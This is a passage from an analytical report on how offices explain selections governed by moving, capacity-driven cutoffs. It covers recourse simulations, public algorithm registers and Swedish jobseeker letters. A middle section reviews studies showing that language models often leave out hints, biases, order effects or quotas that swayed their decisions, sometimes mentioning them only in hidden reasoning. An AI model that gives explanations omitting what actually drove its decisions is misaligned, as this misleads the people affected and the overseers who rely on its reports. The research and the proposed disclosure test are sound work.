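An applicant refused in the first round would have got in with a score of 0.46, but the program's advice was to aim for 0.63. That was good advice for her next application, but it would have been a false explanation of her refusal, because the cutoff she missed was 0.46. When the cutoff moves, an office can't use one number both to explain the last decision and to advise on the next, so a letter that does both needs either two numbers or a warning that the cutoff may change.

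### When the advice itself moves the cutoff

In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) treats the advice as one of the things that set the next cutoff. In his model, the highest-scoring 40 per cent of people get places. Those who are refused all receive advice and act on it, and then everybody competes again, including those who had places. Nobody can exceed a fixed limit on effort, which he measures as the distance between a person's old and new features. He ran the model on four public datasets and two synthetic ones.

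In Jabbari's model, telling people to reach the old cutoff did little better than giving no advice. The model's design almost guarantees this, because the 40 per cent who had places are still above the old cutoff and fill every place again, leaving none for a person who scores exactly at the cutoff. In the simulations by Fonseca and colleagues, people who win places then leave, which frees places for others. Jabbari's result therefore applies better to a benefit that people have to keep requalifying for than to a one-off loan.

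He compares two remedies. The first sets one target, above the old cutoff, for all the refused applicants who can reach it. The second sets a separate target for each person. Personal targets produced the highest success rates but required more effort. On Californian income data, the median effort was 0.59 with a common target and 0.73 with personal ones, close to the limit of 0.75. The common target often required less effort for the same success rate when that rate was low or moderate, and sometimes when it was higher. On the same data with a different scoring model and a limit of 1.5, about 51 per cent of the refused applicants got in under either approach, with an average effort of 0.61 for the common target and 1.11 for personal ones.

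The success rate leaves out the people who lose their places to the newly successful applicants. Out of 100 people, 40 start with places and 60 without. If 51 per cent of the 60 get in, about 31 of the original 40 lose their places. Jabbari acknowledges that people may lose out in this way, but his objective counts only the costs and successes of those who were refused at first.

His method can also decide to give someone no advice. On one synthetic dataset, advising everyone who could reach a target, not just those the method had picked, raised the success rate from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent but more than doubled the wasted effort per refused person. Withholding advice can therefore spare people a futile attempt, but it can also affect some groups more than others. In a test on American census data, the method advised about 84 per cent of the eligible men and 67 per cent of the eligible women,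 because nothing in its objective required equal treatment. Personal targets also raise a problem of honesty, because two applicants who missed the same cutoff could receive different targets, and neither could tell from her target what the cutoff had been.

Jabbari came closest to simulating a change in staffing by varying the share of people who get places. On one synthetic dataset, raising it from 20 to 60 per cent increased the success rate from 7.1 to 26.3 per cent. But within each run the share was the same before and after the advice, so the test compares a small scheme with a large one. It doesn't cover a scheme that shrinks while an applicant is preparing to reapply, as in E's fourth September.

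### Several lenders, and a scoring rule that changes

E had only one scheme to apply to, but someone refused a loan can try other lenders. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, simulated 15 lenders and 200 applicants whom every lender had refused. Each lender had its own scoring model and a limited number of places, with 200 places in total. If every applicant follows the advice that is easiest for her to act on, too many may apply to the same lender.

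Khotanlou and colleagues propose a central planner who assigns applicants to lenders. Everyone gets a place, but some have to satisfy a lender that demands more of them. To measure the loss from limited places, the researchers gave each assignment a value that shrinks as the change required of the applicant gets harder. On credit data, the planner achieved 84.1 per cent of the total value possible if every lender had unlimited room, and on criminal-justice data 83.2 per cent. Moving places to the lenders that applicants could satisfy most easily recovered all of the loss without adding any places. Moving fewer places, to limit disruption, raised the figures to 94.8 and 93.1 per cent.

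The missing 16 or 17 per cent is lost value, not the share of people for whom advice failed. The study does not count how many applicants a full lender would turn away if nobody coordinated them. Each lender's standard also stays fixed, so the difficulty is the same as in the invented office when more cases passed its fixed cutoff than staff could handle. An applicant could meet a lender's standard exactly and find that the lender had no money left.

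In other systems the scoring rule may change along with the cutoff. Yang and Zhu (2026) model this mathematically in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*. A candidate's score is a weighted sum of her features, and in every round the selector chooses new weights to maximize the selected group's average score, with a penalty for very large weights. The best weights are proportional to the average profile of the people selected. If those people have unusually many certificates, certificates count for more, and everyone else is advised to get certificates. The selected group therefore determines both the score others need and which features they must improve.

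Yang and Zhu also assume that effort grows faster than the gap a candidate has to close:

cost = gap² ÷ (2 × strength²),

where the strength measures how much weight the rule gives to features that she can change. By this formula, E's gap of 0.11 to the true September cutoff would take about two and a half times the effort of the 0.07 in her letter. If the rule gives no weight to anything she can change, no amount of effort will help. Effort also becomes more costly as a feature nears its maximum, such as full marks in an exam. Yang and Zhu conclude that early gaps between candidates can widen and persist. Their model is meant for selectors such as universities and employers, which often have no record of right and wrong choices to learn from. It fits the Dutch benefits model less well, because staff trained that model on errors that reviewers had found.

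### How far the results carry over to real offices

A person can follow advice perfectly and still fail if the advice treats the last cutoff as fixed. The table about E alone shows this, and the simulations show that such failures could be common, though not how common they are in practice. Old-cutoff advice almost never succeeded in some of these models and succeeded 40 to 60 per cent of the time in another, largely because the models make different assumptions about who competes again and how people respond.

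Applicants' responses to advice are invented in these simulations, even where the data are real. German Credit has no record of anyone receiving advice or acting on it. Ceccon and colleagues used formulas for how likely people are to give up or to succeed in making a change. Jabbari mostly assumed that everyone follows the advice. When he tested German Credit with only half following it, the success rate fell from 31.2 to 20.9 per cent. A better test would follow real applicants from the advice they received to their next decision. Canada's published cutoffs would supply some of the data, but the test would also need records of what each candidate changed between rounds.

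The simulations also don't cover changes in staffing. In all the models that let the cutoff move, the number or share of places stays the same from one round to the next. This matters for how much an office can be expected to tell applicants. An office can't easily predict how many applicants will improve or how strong the newcomers will be, but it may well know in March that its September budget covers seven places instead of ten. It then has less excuse for telling applicants that the cutoff is 0.62 without warning them that it may change.

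All five studies concern places that people want, but someone trying to avoid a check faces the same problem in reverse. Suppose the invented office tells A's owner that a score below 0.59 would have spared her, and she gets it down to 0.58. If the office then hires staff and the cutoff falls to 0.55, it will select her anyway. Competition could also lower the cutoff, even without new staff. If many people correct whatever raised their scores, the office will go further down the ranking to fill its 60 places. A claimant could then be checked at a lower score than one that spared her the year before.

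## Experiments on whether language models state what decided a case

In the Dutch, American and Canadian systems, a statistical model or a points formula produced the score, and a template or a member of staff supplied any reason. A language model can do both. An office could set up an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps, to open each file, score it or compare it with others, fill 60 places and write a sentence explaining each choice. That sentence might go straight into the letter. The agent can mention the 60 places only if its input included that number, and even then it may leave the number out.

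### What the agent has seen

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compares six ways of asking a language model to screen résumés. The model can shortlist or reject a candidate, grade her from 1 to 5, score her from 0 to 100, mark whether each qualification is present, pick the stronger of two candidates, or rank four. An office that chooses cases for a check has similar options, and the option it picks limits what the agent could truthfully write about the cutoff.

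| Set-up | What the agent has seen | What it could truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| It gets all the files and picks 60 | The pool and the number of places | That there were 60 places, and how the case compared with others |
| It reads one file at a time and knows there are 60 places | The number of places, but not the rest of the pool | That places are limited, but not whether this case will get one |
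| It scores each file, and other software takes the top 60 | Neither | Why the score is high |
| It answers yes or no for each file, with no limit | Neither | Why the file meets the agent's own standard |

The hiring simulation in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) uses the third set-up. A model scores each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the top scorers form the shortlist. A model used this way can't report the cutoff, because it finishes scoring before the cutoff exists. Its sentence may explain the score well, but it becomes an incomplete explanation of the decision when the office copies it into a letter beginning "We selected your claim because". The model is no more to blame for the omission than the Dutch reviewers, who never saw the scores.

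Researchers can create the same gap without meaning to. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of medical triage for Nigerian clinics, models decide whether to refer a patient immediately, refer them the same day or treat them at the clinic, and give a one-sentence reason. One scenario represents hospitals that are nearly full, but it changes only how the researchers score the answers. Every model gets the same prompt, which doesn't mention full hospitals, so a model could cite them only by guessing.

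A model that answers yes or no without a limit still applies some standard, which researchers can estimate. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) asks for the probability that a patient needs emergency care in one query and for a recommendation in another, then works out which trade-off between missed emergencies and needless referrals best explains the answers. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's shortlist from its rejections. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, though it fit the last two models' choices less closely.

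That hidden standard can conflict with the office's cutoff. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3 gave it an average score of 59.5 and still shortlisted it every time. An office with a cutoff of 65 would reject this candidate even though the model had written a sentence explaining why she was suitable.

### The three features a model cites

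A reason is faithful if it reports what determined the decision. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness at the bank BNY with eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. GPT-5.4 counts as four of the eight because they ran it at four levels of reasoning effort.

In the first task, a model read an invented client's profile with 18 features, such as age, income and financial goals. It chose the best of 13 financial advisors and named the three client features that had influenced it most. In the second, it read an ordinary request with three or four risky passages added, such as profanity or an attempt to get around a chatbot's safety rules. It rated the risk from 1 to 5 and named the three most influential types of passage. Each task had 100 inputs.

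The researchers then changed the inputs to see what the decision depended on. To test whether a feature was necessary, they changed it and left everything else alone. In a client's profile they put in the most different valid value, so that the lowest income band became the highest, and in a risky prompt they deleted the passage. To test whether a feature was sufficient, they kept it and removed the others, marking the other 17 client features as unknown or deleting the other risky passages. They ran each version three times:

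necessity = runs in which changing the feature changed the output ÷ valid runs

sufficiency = runs in which keeping only that feature preserved the output ÷ valid runs.

| Average across the eight models | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| An uncited feature was more necessary than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited feature was more sufficient than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |
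| Correlation between the order of citation and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between the order of citation and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |

In more than half of the advisor choices, the three cited features were not the three most influential. This standard is demanding, and a model that named three of the 18 features at random would miss the top three 815 times in 816 if no two features tied, so the citations are still quite informative. With only three runs per feature, one of the 15 uncited features could also outrank the weakest cited one by chance. The lower rates for risky prompts are partly due to the design, because when a prompt has four risky passages, a model that names three of them leaves at most one relevant type uncited.

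The omitted features still mattered, though. In the advisor task, the strongest uncited feature had an average necessity of 0.698, compared with 0.731 for the feature cited first and 0.583 for the one cited second. In the other task, models cited attempts to get around safety rules most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more. A model may name the most striking feature rather than the one that made the most difference.

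In the advisor task, GPT-5.4 left out a more sufficient feature in 76 per cent of its answers with reasoning turned off, and in 40 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of its three features did not improve as steadily with more reasoning.

These figures don't measure whether a model would mention a capacity-driven cutoff. Pawar and colleagues kept the same 13 advisors throughout, so they never measured how much the choice depended on who else was available. The models also had to pick their three features from a fixed list of client features, which made their answers much more consistent. When the researchers repeated the same question, about 24 per cent of the cited positions changed with the list, compared with about 93 per cent without it. But the list also prevented the models from citing the pool of advisors. An office that gives its agent a drop-down list of case features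 will likewise get only those features as reasons, whatever the agent has seen.

### Influences that models leave out

Other experiments add an influence outside the facts of the question and check whether the model mentions it. They mostly examine the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin's team added cues to the prompt, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that the cues swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them.

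In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. He asked 498 questions with and without each hint, and 10,276 answers switched to the hinted option. Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, nearly double the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A second method of judging the same answers gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent.

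These figures come mainly from the chain of thought, which the person whose case is selected would probably never see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, checked the chain of thought and the visible answer separately. In 55.4 per cent of cases where a model followed a hint, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. In 32.4 per cent they appeared in both, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in its chain of thought 93 per cent of the time but never in its answers.

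The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Young searched for keywords that included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by accident in a long chain of thought than in a short answer. Even if the gap is only half as large, an office that finds the quota in an agent's chain of thought can't assume that the letter mentions it too.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole approach. They argue that an explanation compresses a complicated computation into a few sentences, so leaving out a hint may make it incomplete without making it unfaithful. In their own hint test, three small models failed at least 80 per cent of the time. They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots; if the answer changed, the text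 had contributed to it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed one of the other tests.

They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from the model Gemma mentioned it was close to 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that the model can report the hint and often just doesn't. That may well be right, but someone whose case is selected gets one letter, not 16. If every explanation had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of about 13 per cent would be enough to produce that result:

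1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.9.

People also normally leave things out of their explanations, and language models learn from those explanations. For *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) had three people rate a set of GPT-4's answers. At least two raters agreed that 137 answers contained an explanation, and that 79 of those explanations listed contributing factors. Kunz and Kuhlmann see this as the same kind of selectivity found in human explanations.

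It is unclear whether a model would treat a quota like a hint. Most of the hints are misleading or improper, and a model may have learned to leave a leaked answer key out of its explanation. A quota is a legitimate instruction, so that reason for omitting it doesn't apply. But Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If models mostly mention influences that look suspicious, they may leave out an ordinary one such as the number of places.

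### When labels or order change the choice

In some experiments, the model has to choose between two texts or decide on an application, which is closer to selecting cases. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to pick the better of two texts and give a short reason. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. For factual answers, the swap changed how often GPT-4o picked the first text by 30 percentage points. For creative writing, it changed how often Claude 3 Haiku did so by 71 points. Neither model's reasons ever mentioned the dates. Gemma and Qwen mentioned them in about half of their reasons for the factual answers, but the labels still affected their choices.

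Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unmentioned influences on models' decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail of an application at a time and examined the model's reasons only where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the flipped decisions. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one and said the applicant's good credit outweighed it in the other.

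These models sometimes disclosed what influenced their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues list the influences that at least one model hid. When another model did not hide one of these influences, it was usually because that model had cited the influence openly.

Unlike an applicant's religion, the order in which an agent reads the files isn't part of any application. Roy and colleagues gave models four résumés in all 24 possible orders and asked them to pick one. The strongest candidate was most likely to be picked when her résumé came last. But in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models favoured options near the start as the list grew longer. An office therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the same position always has the advantage.

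*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest view of what happens to the reasons models give. The researchers took 1,858 designs for machine-learning experiments, made a copy of each with a flaw added, and asked models which of the two was sounder, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66 per cent of the time, but was correct in both orders for only 43 per cent of the pairs. The order therefore changed its choice in about 46 per cent of pairs, since each such pair counts as half correct in the first figure and as incorrect in the second. The researchers had removed the easier pairs, so order would probably matter less in a typical set.

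In one pair, a model that saw the sound design first wrote that leaving out certain failures "raises a red flag", but it praised the same step when it saw the flawed design first. The first reason is accurate, and the second misjudges the design. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its reason for the correct choice identified the added flaw 92 per cent of the time. Those that did were right about the design, but the model would have chosen differently if the researchers had swapped the two texts.

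Ebadian and colleagues did not count how many reasons mentioned the order, and Roy and colleagues' results on order are about choices, not reasons. No published study appears to have changed the number of places and checked the stated reasons. *TRIAGE* (2026) varies a budget that models must divide among problems, but its results are about how well they plan. How an agent would explain a capacity-driven cutoff can therefore only be inferred from tests of other influences.

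### A test that changes only the number of places

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would give an agent 50 benefit claims and tell it to select either 10 or 15 for a check, with a reason for each.

1. Keep the claims, their order and all the other instructions the same, and change only the number of places.
2. Run each version about 20 times. Roy and colleagues did this for every résumé, because a model's answers can vary even when the input doesn't.
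3. Record which claims flip, meaning that the agent usually selects them with 15 places and usually doesn't with 10.
4. Read the reasons for the flipped claims in the 15-place version, and count how many cite the limit.
5. Repeat everything with the claims in other orders and with other sets of claims.

The main result would be

disclosure rate = flipped claims whose reason cites the limit ÷ all flipped claims.

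An agent that ranks consistently would change its decision on exactly five claims per set, or 500 across 100 sets. Including all the selected claims would make the effect harder to detect, because the ten strongest are selected either way.

The researchers would need to decide what counts as citing the limit. "I have selected 15 claims" only repeats the instruction, while "This claim was among the 15 strongest, and there was room for 15" gives the limit as part of the reason. Arcuschin and colleagues make the same distinction between stating a fact and using it as a justification. Young's two methods differed by 13 points on the same answers, so people should check at least a sample by hand.

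It would also help to count how often the agent cites the limit for claims that don't flip. These invented results show why:

| Agent | Cites the limit for flipped claims | Cites the limit for other selected claims | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 5% | It almost always leaves the limit out |
| Q | 95% | 95% | It adds the same sentence to every reason |
| R | 90% | 10% | It cites the limit mainly where the limit mattered |

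Agent Q discloses the limit but doesn't help a person with a marginal claim see that it was close. Agent R does, but to do so it must keep track of roughly where each claim ranked.

The experiment should include an agent that scores claims without seeing the limit, while other software takes the top 10 or 15. This agent's disclosure rate ought to be zero. If it sometimes writes that places were scarce, it is guessing, and a high rate for an agent that has seen the limit would be less convincing. Comparing scores would also help. If an agent that knows the limit scores the same claim lower when there are fewer places, capacity is affecting how it judges the features, not just where it sets the cutoff.

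### Asking "why this week?"

Another version would test how the agent explains a change over time. The agent selects 10 claims in the first week and 15 in the second, and keeps a log of both rounds. A claimant who was passed over in the first week and selected in the second, with no change to their file, then asks, "Why this week and not last?" The number of places should be in the log but not in the question, since the agent could otherwise just repeat it from the question.

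If the agent rarely cites the limit in its ordinary reasons but usually cites it when asked this question, it can identify the cause and was leaving it out. The office could fix that by changing the instructions. It would be more serious if the agent was given the log and still cited the claimant's irregular income, which was the same in both weeks.

Some trials need a correct answer other than "we had more places." In one, the number of places would stay the same while several stronger claims left the pool. In another, the claimant's file would have changed. An agent that always answered "we had more places" would get both wrong, as it would for the Canadian candidate who got her invitation in the smaller of two rounds. In a third trial, the log would be missing, and the correct answer would be that the agent can't tell.

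### Misreporting and omission

A reason can fail by misreporting the features or by leaving out the cutoff. Suppose irregular income and changes of address raised case A's score, and the office selects the case in a week with 60 places.

| The agent's reason for selecting case A | Features | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| "The claimant's age and postcode suggest an error." | Misreported | Omitted |
| "The claimant's age put this among the 60 highest, and we had 60 places." | Misreported | Stated |
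| "Irregular income and changes of address raised the score." | Accurate | Omitted |
| "Irregular income and changes of address put this among the 60 highest, and we had 60 places." | Accurate | Stated |

An agent that always wrote the third reason could get a perfect result in a test like Pawar and colleagues', even though its disclosure rate would be zero. Training a model to name the right features might therefore do nothing to correct the omission. A standard sentence about capacity would make the second reason appear to disclose more than it does.

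Zaman and Srivastava's defence of incomplete explanations is less convincing when the explanation omits the number of places than when it omits details of the model's internal workings. Nobody can expect a sentence to describe everything that happens inside a language model, but it could easily include the number of places, which is a single figure in the agent's instructions.

The number of places also affects the test for misreporting, although the two failures are separate. Suppose irregular income adds 0.05 to A's score of 0.62, and the changes of address add 0.02. With 60 places, the cutoff is 0.59. Irregular income is necessary because A would score 0.57 without it and not be selected. The changes of address are not necessary, because A would score 0.60 without them and still be selected. With 50 places, the cutoff is about 0.61, and A would not be selected if either feature were absent.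 The changes of address are then necessary too, although the claim is the same. Case B ranks so high that the office might still select it if any one of its features were removed, in which case none of them would count as necessary.

Researchers can avoid this by testing what changes the score rather than what changes the selection. If they test the selection, they need to do so at several staffing levels, because an explanation that includes every necessary feature in a fully staffed week may omit one when there are ten fewer places.

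## Ways to state the cutoff, compared on one case

Whether a person or an agent writes to A's owner, the office has to decide how fully to explain A's selection. That week A scored 0.62 and ranked 46th of 1,000 claims. The office could check 60 claims, and the lowest score it checked was 0.59. The explanation could take any of these five forms.

| Form | What A's owner could read |
|---|---|
| Features only | "We selected your claim because of irregular income and three recent changes of address." |
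| Features and capacity | The same sentence, then: "We check the claims with the highest scores, and we could check 60 this week." |
| Features, score, rank and cutoff | The same sentence, then: "Your claim scored 0.62 and ranked 46th of 1,000. We checked the top 60, and the lowest score among them was 0.59." |
| Features and frequency | The same sentence, then: "We would have selected a claim with this score in 15 of the last 21 weeks." |
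| Public notice | Nothing in the letter. On the website: "A computer model scores all claims. We check those with the highest scores, as far as our staff allow." |

### What A's owner can do with each

The features-only letter explains why the office picked her claim and not the one ranked 300th. It also lets her correct mistakes. If she has moved once, not three times, she can tell the office, and a reviewer who reads the same sentence knows where to start. The letter takes little work, provided the office can name the features reliably. But it doesn't show her whether a correction would have changed anything, or that the office would have left her claim alone if it had only 45 places.

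Adding "we could check 60 this week" removes the suggestion of a fixed standard. The office can conveniently paste the sentence into all 60 letters, but then the owners of the 5th and 58th claims read the same words. The sentence also doesn't fully answer "why this week and not last?", because she doesn't know that the office had 40 places the week before. Adding last week's number would answer it, as long as the rest of the pool had stayed much the same.

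With the score, rank and cutoff, A's owner can work out that 15 fewer places or a score about 0.03 lower would have spared her. This form suits a court or an auditor, who can compare each figure with the office's records. It also requires the most from the office, which has to keep those records, defend the score and accept some risk of gaming. The figures may mean little to A's owner, as the reoffending rates did to people in the jury-duty experiment, and she still can't tell whether 60 places is a lot for this office.

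The frequency tells her how much depended on the week, and she doesn't need to understand the scale. The office compares her score with each past cutoff:

frequency = weeks with a cutoff of 0.62 or lower ÷ weeks counted = 15 ÷ 21, or about 71 per cent.

The office needs only a list of the 21 cutoffs for this, if the model has not changed. If the office retrained it ten weeks ago, the older cutoffs are on a different scale, and the office has to rescore her claim with the old version or leave out the weeks before the retraining. It also has to fix the number of weeks in advance. If capacity rose by one place a week from 40 to 60, the six weeks in which the office would have passed A over were the first six. The office could then send a letter covering only the last 15 weeks and truthfully report that it would have selected her every time.

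This form suits the person selected, who probably wants to know whether to expect another check. If people have only one chance of being selected, as most Dutch benefit applicants did, she can learn from it what would have happened if she had applied in a different week. A court would find it less useful, because the other weeks are not in dispute.

The public notice contains no answers to A's questions. But the office writes it only once, and it can reach people who have never been selected, including those still deciding whether to apply. It suits a parliament or a journalist who wants to know how the office chooses.

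### Why case B needs less

The features-only letter doesn't mislead B's owner, because the office would have had to lose 56 of its 60 places before it passed over her claim. It would have had to lose 15 places to pass over A, and three to pass over the case ranked 58th.

The sentence about 60 places would be true in B's letter, but it might suggest that a few absences would have spared her. "In 21 of the last 21 weeks" would be harmless but add little. A fuller account of the features would help more, since only a large change in them would have changed the outcome. The opposite holds for the 58th case, where a few absences or one slightly wrong figure in the file could have decided the outcome.

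### What the office has to record

Nobody can check a figure in a letter unless the office saved it when it made the selection.

| Record | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|
| Score | Whether correcting an error would take the claim below the cutoff |
| Rank and pool size | That the claim was 46th of 1,000 |
| Capacity, and how the office set it | That 60 was the number staff could handle, and not just the number selected |
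| Cutoff | That the office passed over no higher-scoring claim, and that "15 of 21" is right |
| Date | Which pool and which week's capacity applied |
| Model version | That scores from different weeks are comparable |
| Human override | Why staff skipped a claim above the cutoff or took one below it |

Capacity is the easiest of these to get wrong. If the log holds only the number of claims selected, nobody can use it to test the statement "we could check 60". A manager who decided to check 60 when staff had time for 80 can then present a choice as a limit. Before it runs the selection, the office should therefore save the staffing and backlog figures it used to set capacity.

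Overrides can make an otherwise true statement of the cutoff false. In an environmental inspection scheme in the Dutch Algorithm Register, coordinators work down a priority list but sometimes skip a company based on their own view of the environmental risk, and they can also add inspections by hand. If they skip the company ranked 10th and go on to the 61st, the 61st is inspected because of the skip as well as its score. Another entry in the register, for inspections under the metrology law, describes limits on how many sites of one chain may appear on the list. A site can therefore go uninspected because of other sites in its chain, even if it has the same features as a site that made the list.

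The office draws half of the metrology inspections at random. The log also needs a mark for these cases, because their features did not affect their selection.

For the invented office, this comes to 1,000 short rows a week. Most are about people it didn't select, and it needs those rows to prove anyone's rank. It can show them to an auditor without putting other claimants' details in a letter.

### What public registers show

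The Dutch government launched its national register in late 2022. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it held 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, and 513 organisations had joined by June. The entries have headings for the purpose, human intervention, risk management, data and technical design. None of these is for the cutoff or the number of cases selected, so readers learn about either only if the organisation chooses to include it.

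Some entries make it clear that the highest-ranked cases get the attention. The Algorithm Register's *IPA risk model*, which scores asbestos removal jobs, says that labour inspectors can choose the sites with the highest scores, but gives neither a cutoff nor the number of inspections. The register's *Risk prioritisation tool (RPI)* describes using surveillance capacity on the companies that matter most for the environment. A company's score there rises partly with the time since its last inspection, which partly depends on how many inspections the office managed in earlier years, so even an explanation that lists only the features can reflect past capacity.

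UWV, the agency that pays Dutch unemployment benefit, uses a model to look for people who may have lost their jobs through their own fault. In UWV's 2023 annual report magazine, an official said that a limited budget always forces choices, and that using data lets the agency concentrate on the 5 per cent of clients with a raised chance of breaking the rules. The Algorithm Register's *Risk scan of Negligent Unemployment* doesn't mention the budget or give a threshold. It says that the agency adds randomly chosen applications (30 per cent) and that reviewers don't know which ones they are. According to UWV's 2020 annual report, the agency guards against prejudice by showing reviewers only that an application needs checking, not why. The true reason for a check can therefore be found afterwards only in the system's log.

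The fullest account of a selection rule concerns healthcare professionals who renew their registration. The Algorithm Register's June 2024 entry, *BIG re-registration selection model*, describes a decision tree that labelled some applications "high risk". Staff could choose among 16 trees with different depths and group sizes. According to the entry, the threshold values are clear and can be explained in a particular case, but it doesn't list them. The register's June 2026 entry, *BIG Re-registration Selection Model*, describes a points system instead. The office always asks for evidence if an application's points exceed a set maximum. It draws a sample from the applications below that maximum, and those with more points are more likely to be selected. The entry gives neither the maximum nor the set percentage that determines the sample's size.

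An applicant who reads this still can't work out her own chances, but she knows that two people with the same points can be treated differently, and why. Few other entries would tell her as much. *Whitepaper 5 sterren model* (2024), by the Dutch open-government campaign group Open State Foundation, complained that the information in the register was often of limited value and didn't give different kinds of readers real insight into how algorithms work or affect people.

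The British government announced in February 2024 that every central department would have to publish such records, according to its *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published one, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in December 2025. The model flags possibly fraudulent requests for an early benefit payment, and an employee then decides each case. The record gives no threshold. The British form has a field for "frequency and scale of usage", where a reader would expect to find the number of checks, but DWP withheld that information, along with the model's architecture, version and training data, under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement.

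The standard allows this. In a case before the Information Commissioner's Office, DWP explained that departments generally needn't publish anything that an exemption in information law would cover. But thresholds are missing for other reasons too. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that marks claimants' messages as urgent when their weight passes a "chosen threshold", but it also omits the value, although it is hard to see how publishing it would help anyone commit fraud.

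DWP reports that in 2024/25 the advances model was about three times as good at finding fraud risk as a random control group, and that legitimate requests it flagged typically took a day longer to pay than those approved automatically. The first figure is an average over everyone flagged. The rate among requests that were only just flagged would be more useful for judging the cutoff, because those people would have been paid without a check if the department had been a little busier.

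Claimants themselves get only a general notice. In its fairness assessment, DWP points to its privacy policy, which says that DWP may use their data to detect fraud and mentions artificial intelligence as one way of processing it.

### How a Swedish letter reads

Sweden's public employment service has sent letters much like A's features-only letter. Alexander Berman analysed them line by line in *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (2024). The letters concern Prepare and Match, a programme in which jobseekers get guidance or training from a provider of their choice. A neural network estimates a person's chance of finding work within six months. A separate rule combines that estimate with how long the person has been unemployed and puts them in one of three groups: too near to the job market, suitable for the programme, or too far away. The agency adjusts the boundaries between the groups from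 time to time, partly to meet targets for the number of places, which depend on its budget.

Someone who gets a place reads that the agency compared her information with statistics, and that four factors, such as her city of residence, contributed most to the assessment. Someone who doesn't get one has to ask for a written reason. The agency doesn't mention the boundaries in its letters or on its website. As Berman points out, a person can lose her place because a boundary has moved, and never find out. "Too far away from the job market" sounds like a description of her alone, but it depends partly on the agency's budget.

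The budget may play a large part in setting the cutoff. The agency had compared several models under the same limit on places, and Berman notes that without the limit it could have been more accurate than those models by admitting everyone.

The list of factors always puts unemployment duration first, whether or not it mattered most. Berman imagines a 50-year-old who has been out of work for two weeks and has an estimated 40 per cent chance of finding a job. The agency decides she is too near to the job market and lists her age among the reasons, although her age lowered her estimated chance and so counted against that decision. Caseworkers, who see a similar list, have complained that one sometimes "cannot really understand what tilts the scale".

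He drafts two better letters. The first explains that the agency places people in the three groups according to their estimated need for support and its "current enrolment criteria". This is close to the capacity form, but only the word "current" hints that the criteria move, and he doesn't mention that they move because of money. The second letter is similar to the form with the cutoff. It gives her need for support as 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and adds that the agency currently recommends the programme for scores from 3 to 7, so she can see that she is one point above the lower boundary. A letter about a programme for the middle of a ranking needs both boundaries, because the agency can save places by raising the lower one or lowering the upper one.

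Berman did not test either version on jobseekers. His evidence is a close reading, backed by earlier research on what jobseekers want from such tools, so it shows where a reader could go wrong but not how many do. He also leaves open how much the agency should disclose about its targets. Still, the agency set the boundaries itself and could have described them, so the omission he found doesn't come from the neural network being hard to interpret.

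### Drawing lots near the cutoff

Another way to deal with a marginal case is to accept that ranks 60 and 61 don't differ in any way that matters. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. In Broome's sense, a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that she get it, for instance because she needs or deserves it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, only a lottery treats them fairly. Broome adds that if equal claims call for equal chances, a slightly weaker claim can hardly call for no chance. People with weaker claims should therefore have a smaller chance, but still some chance.

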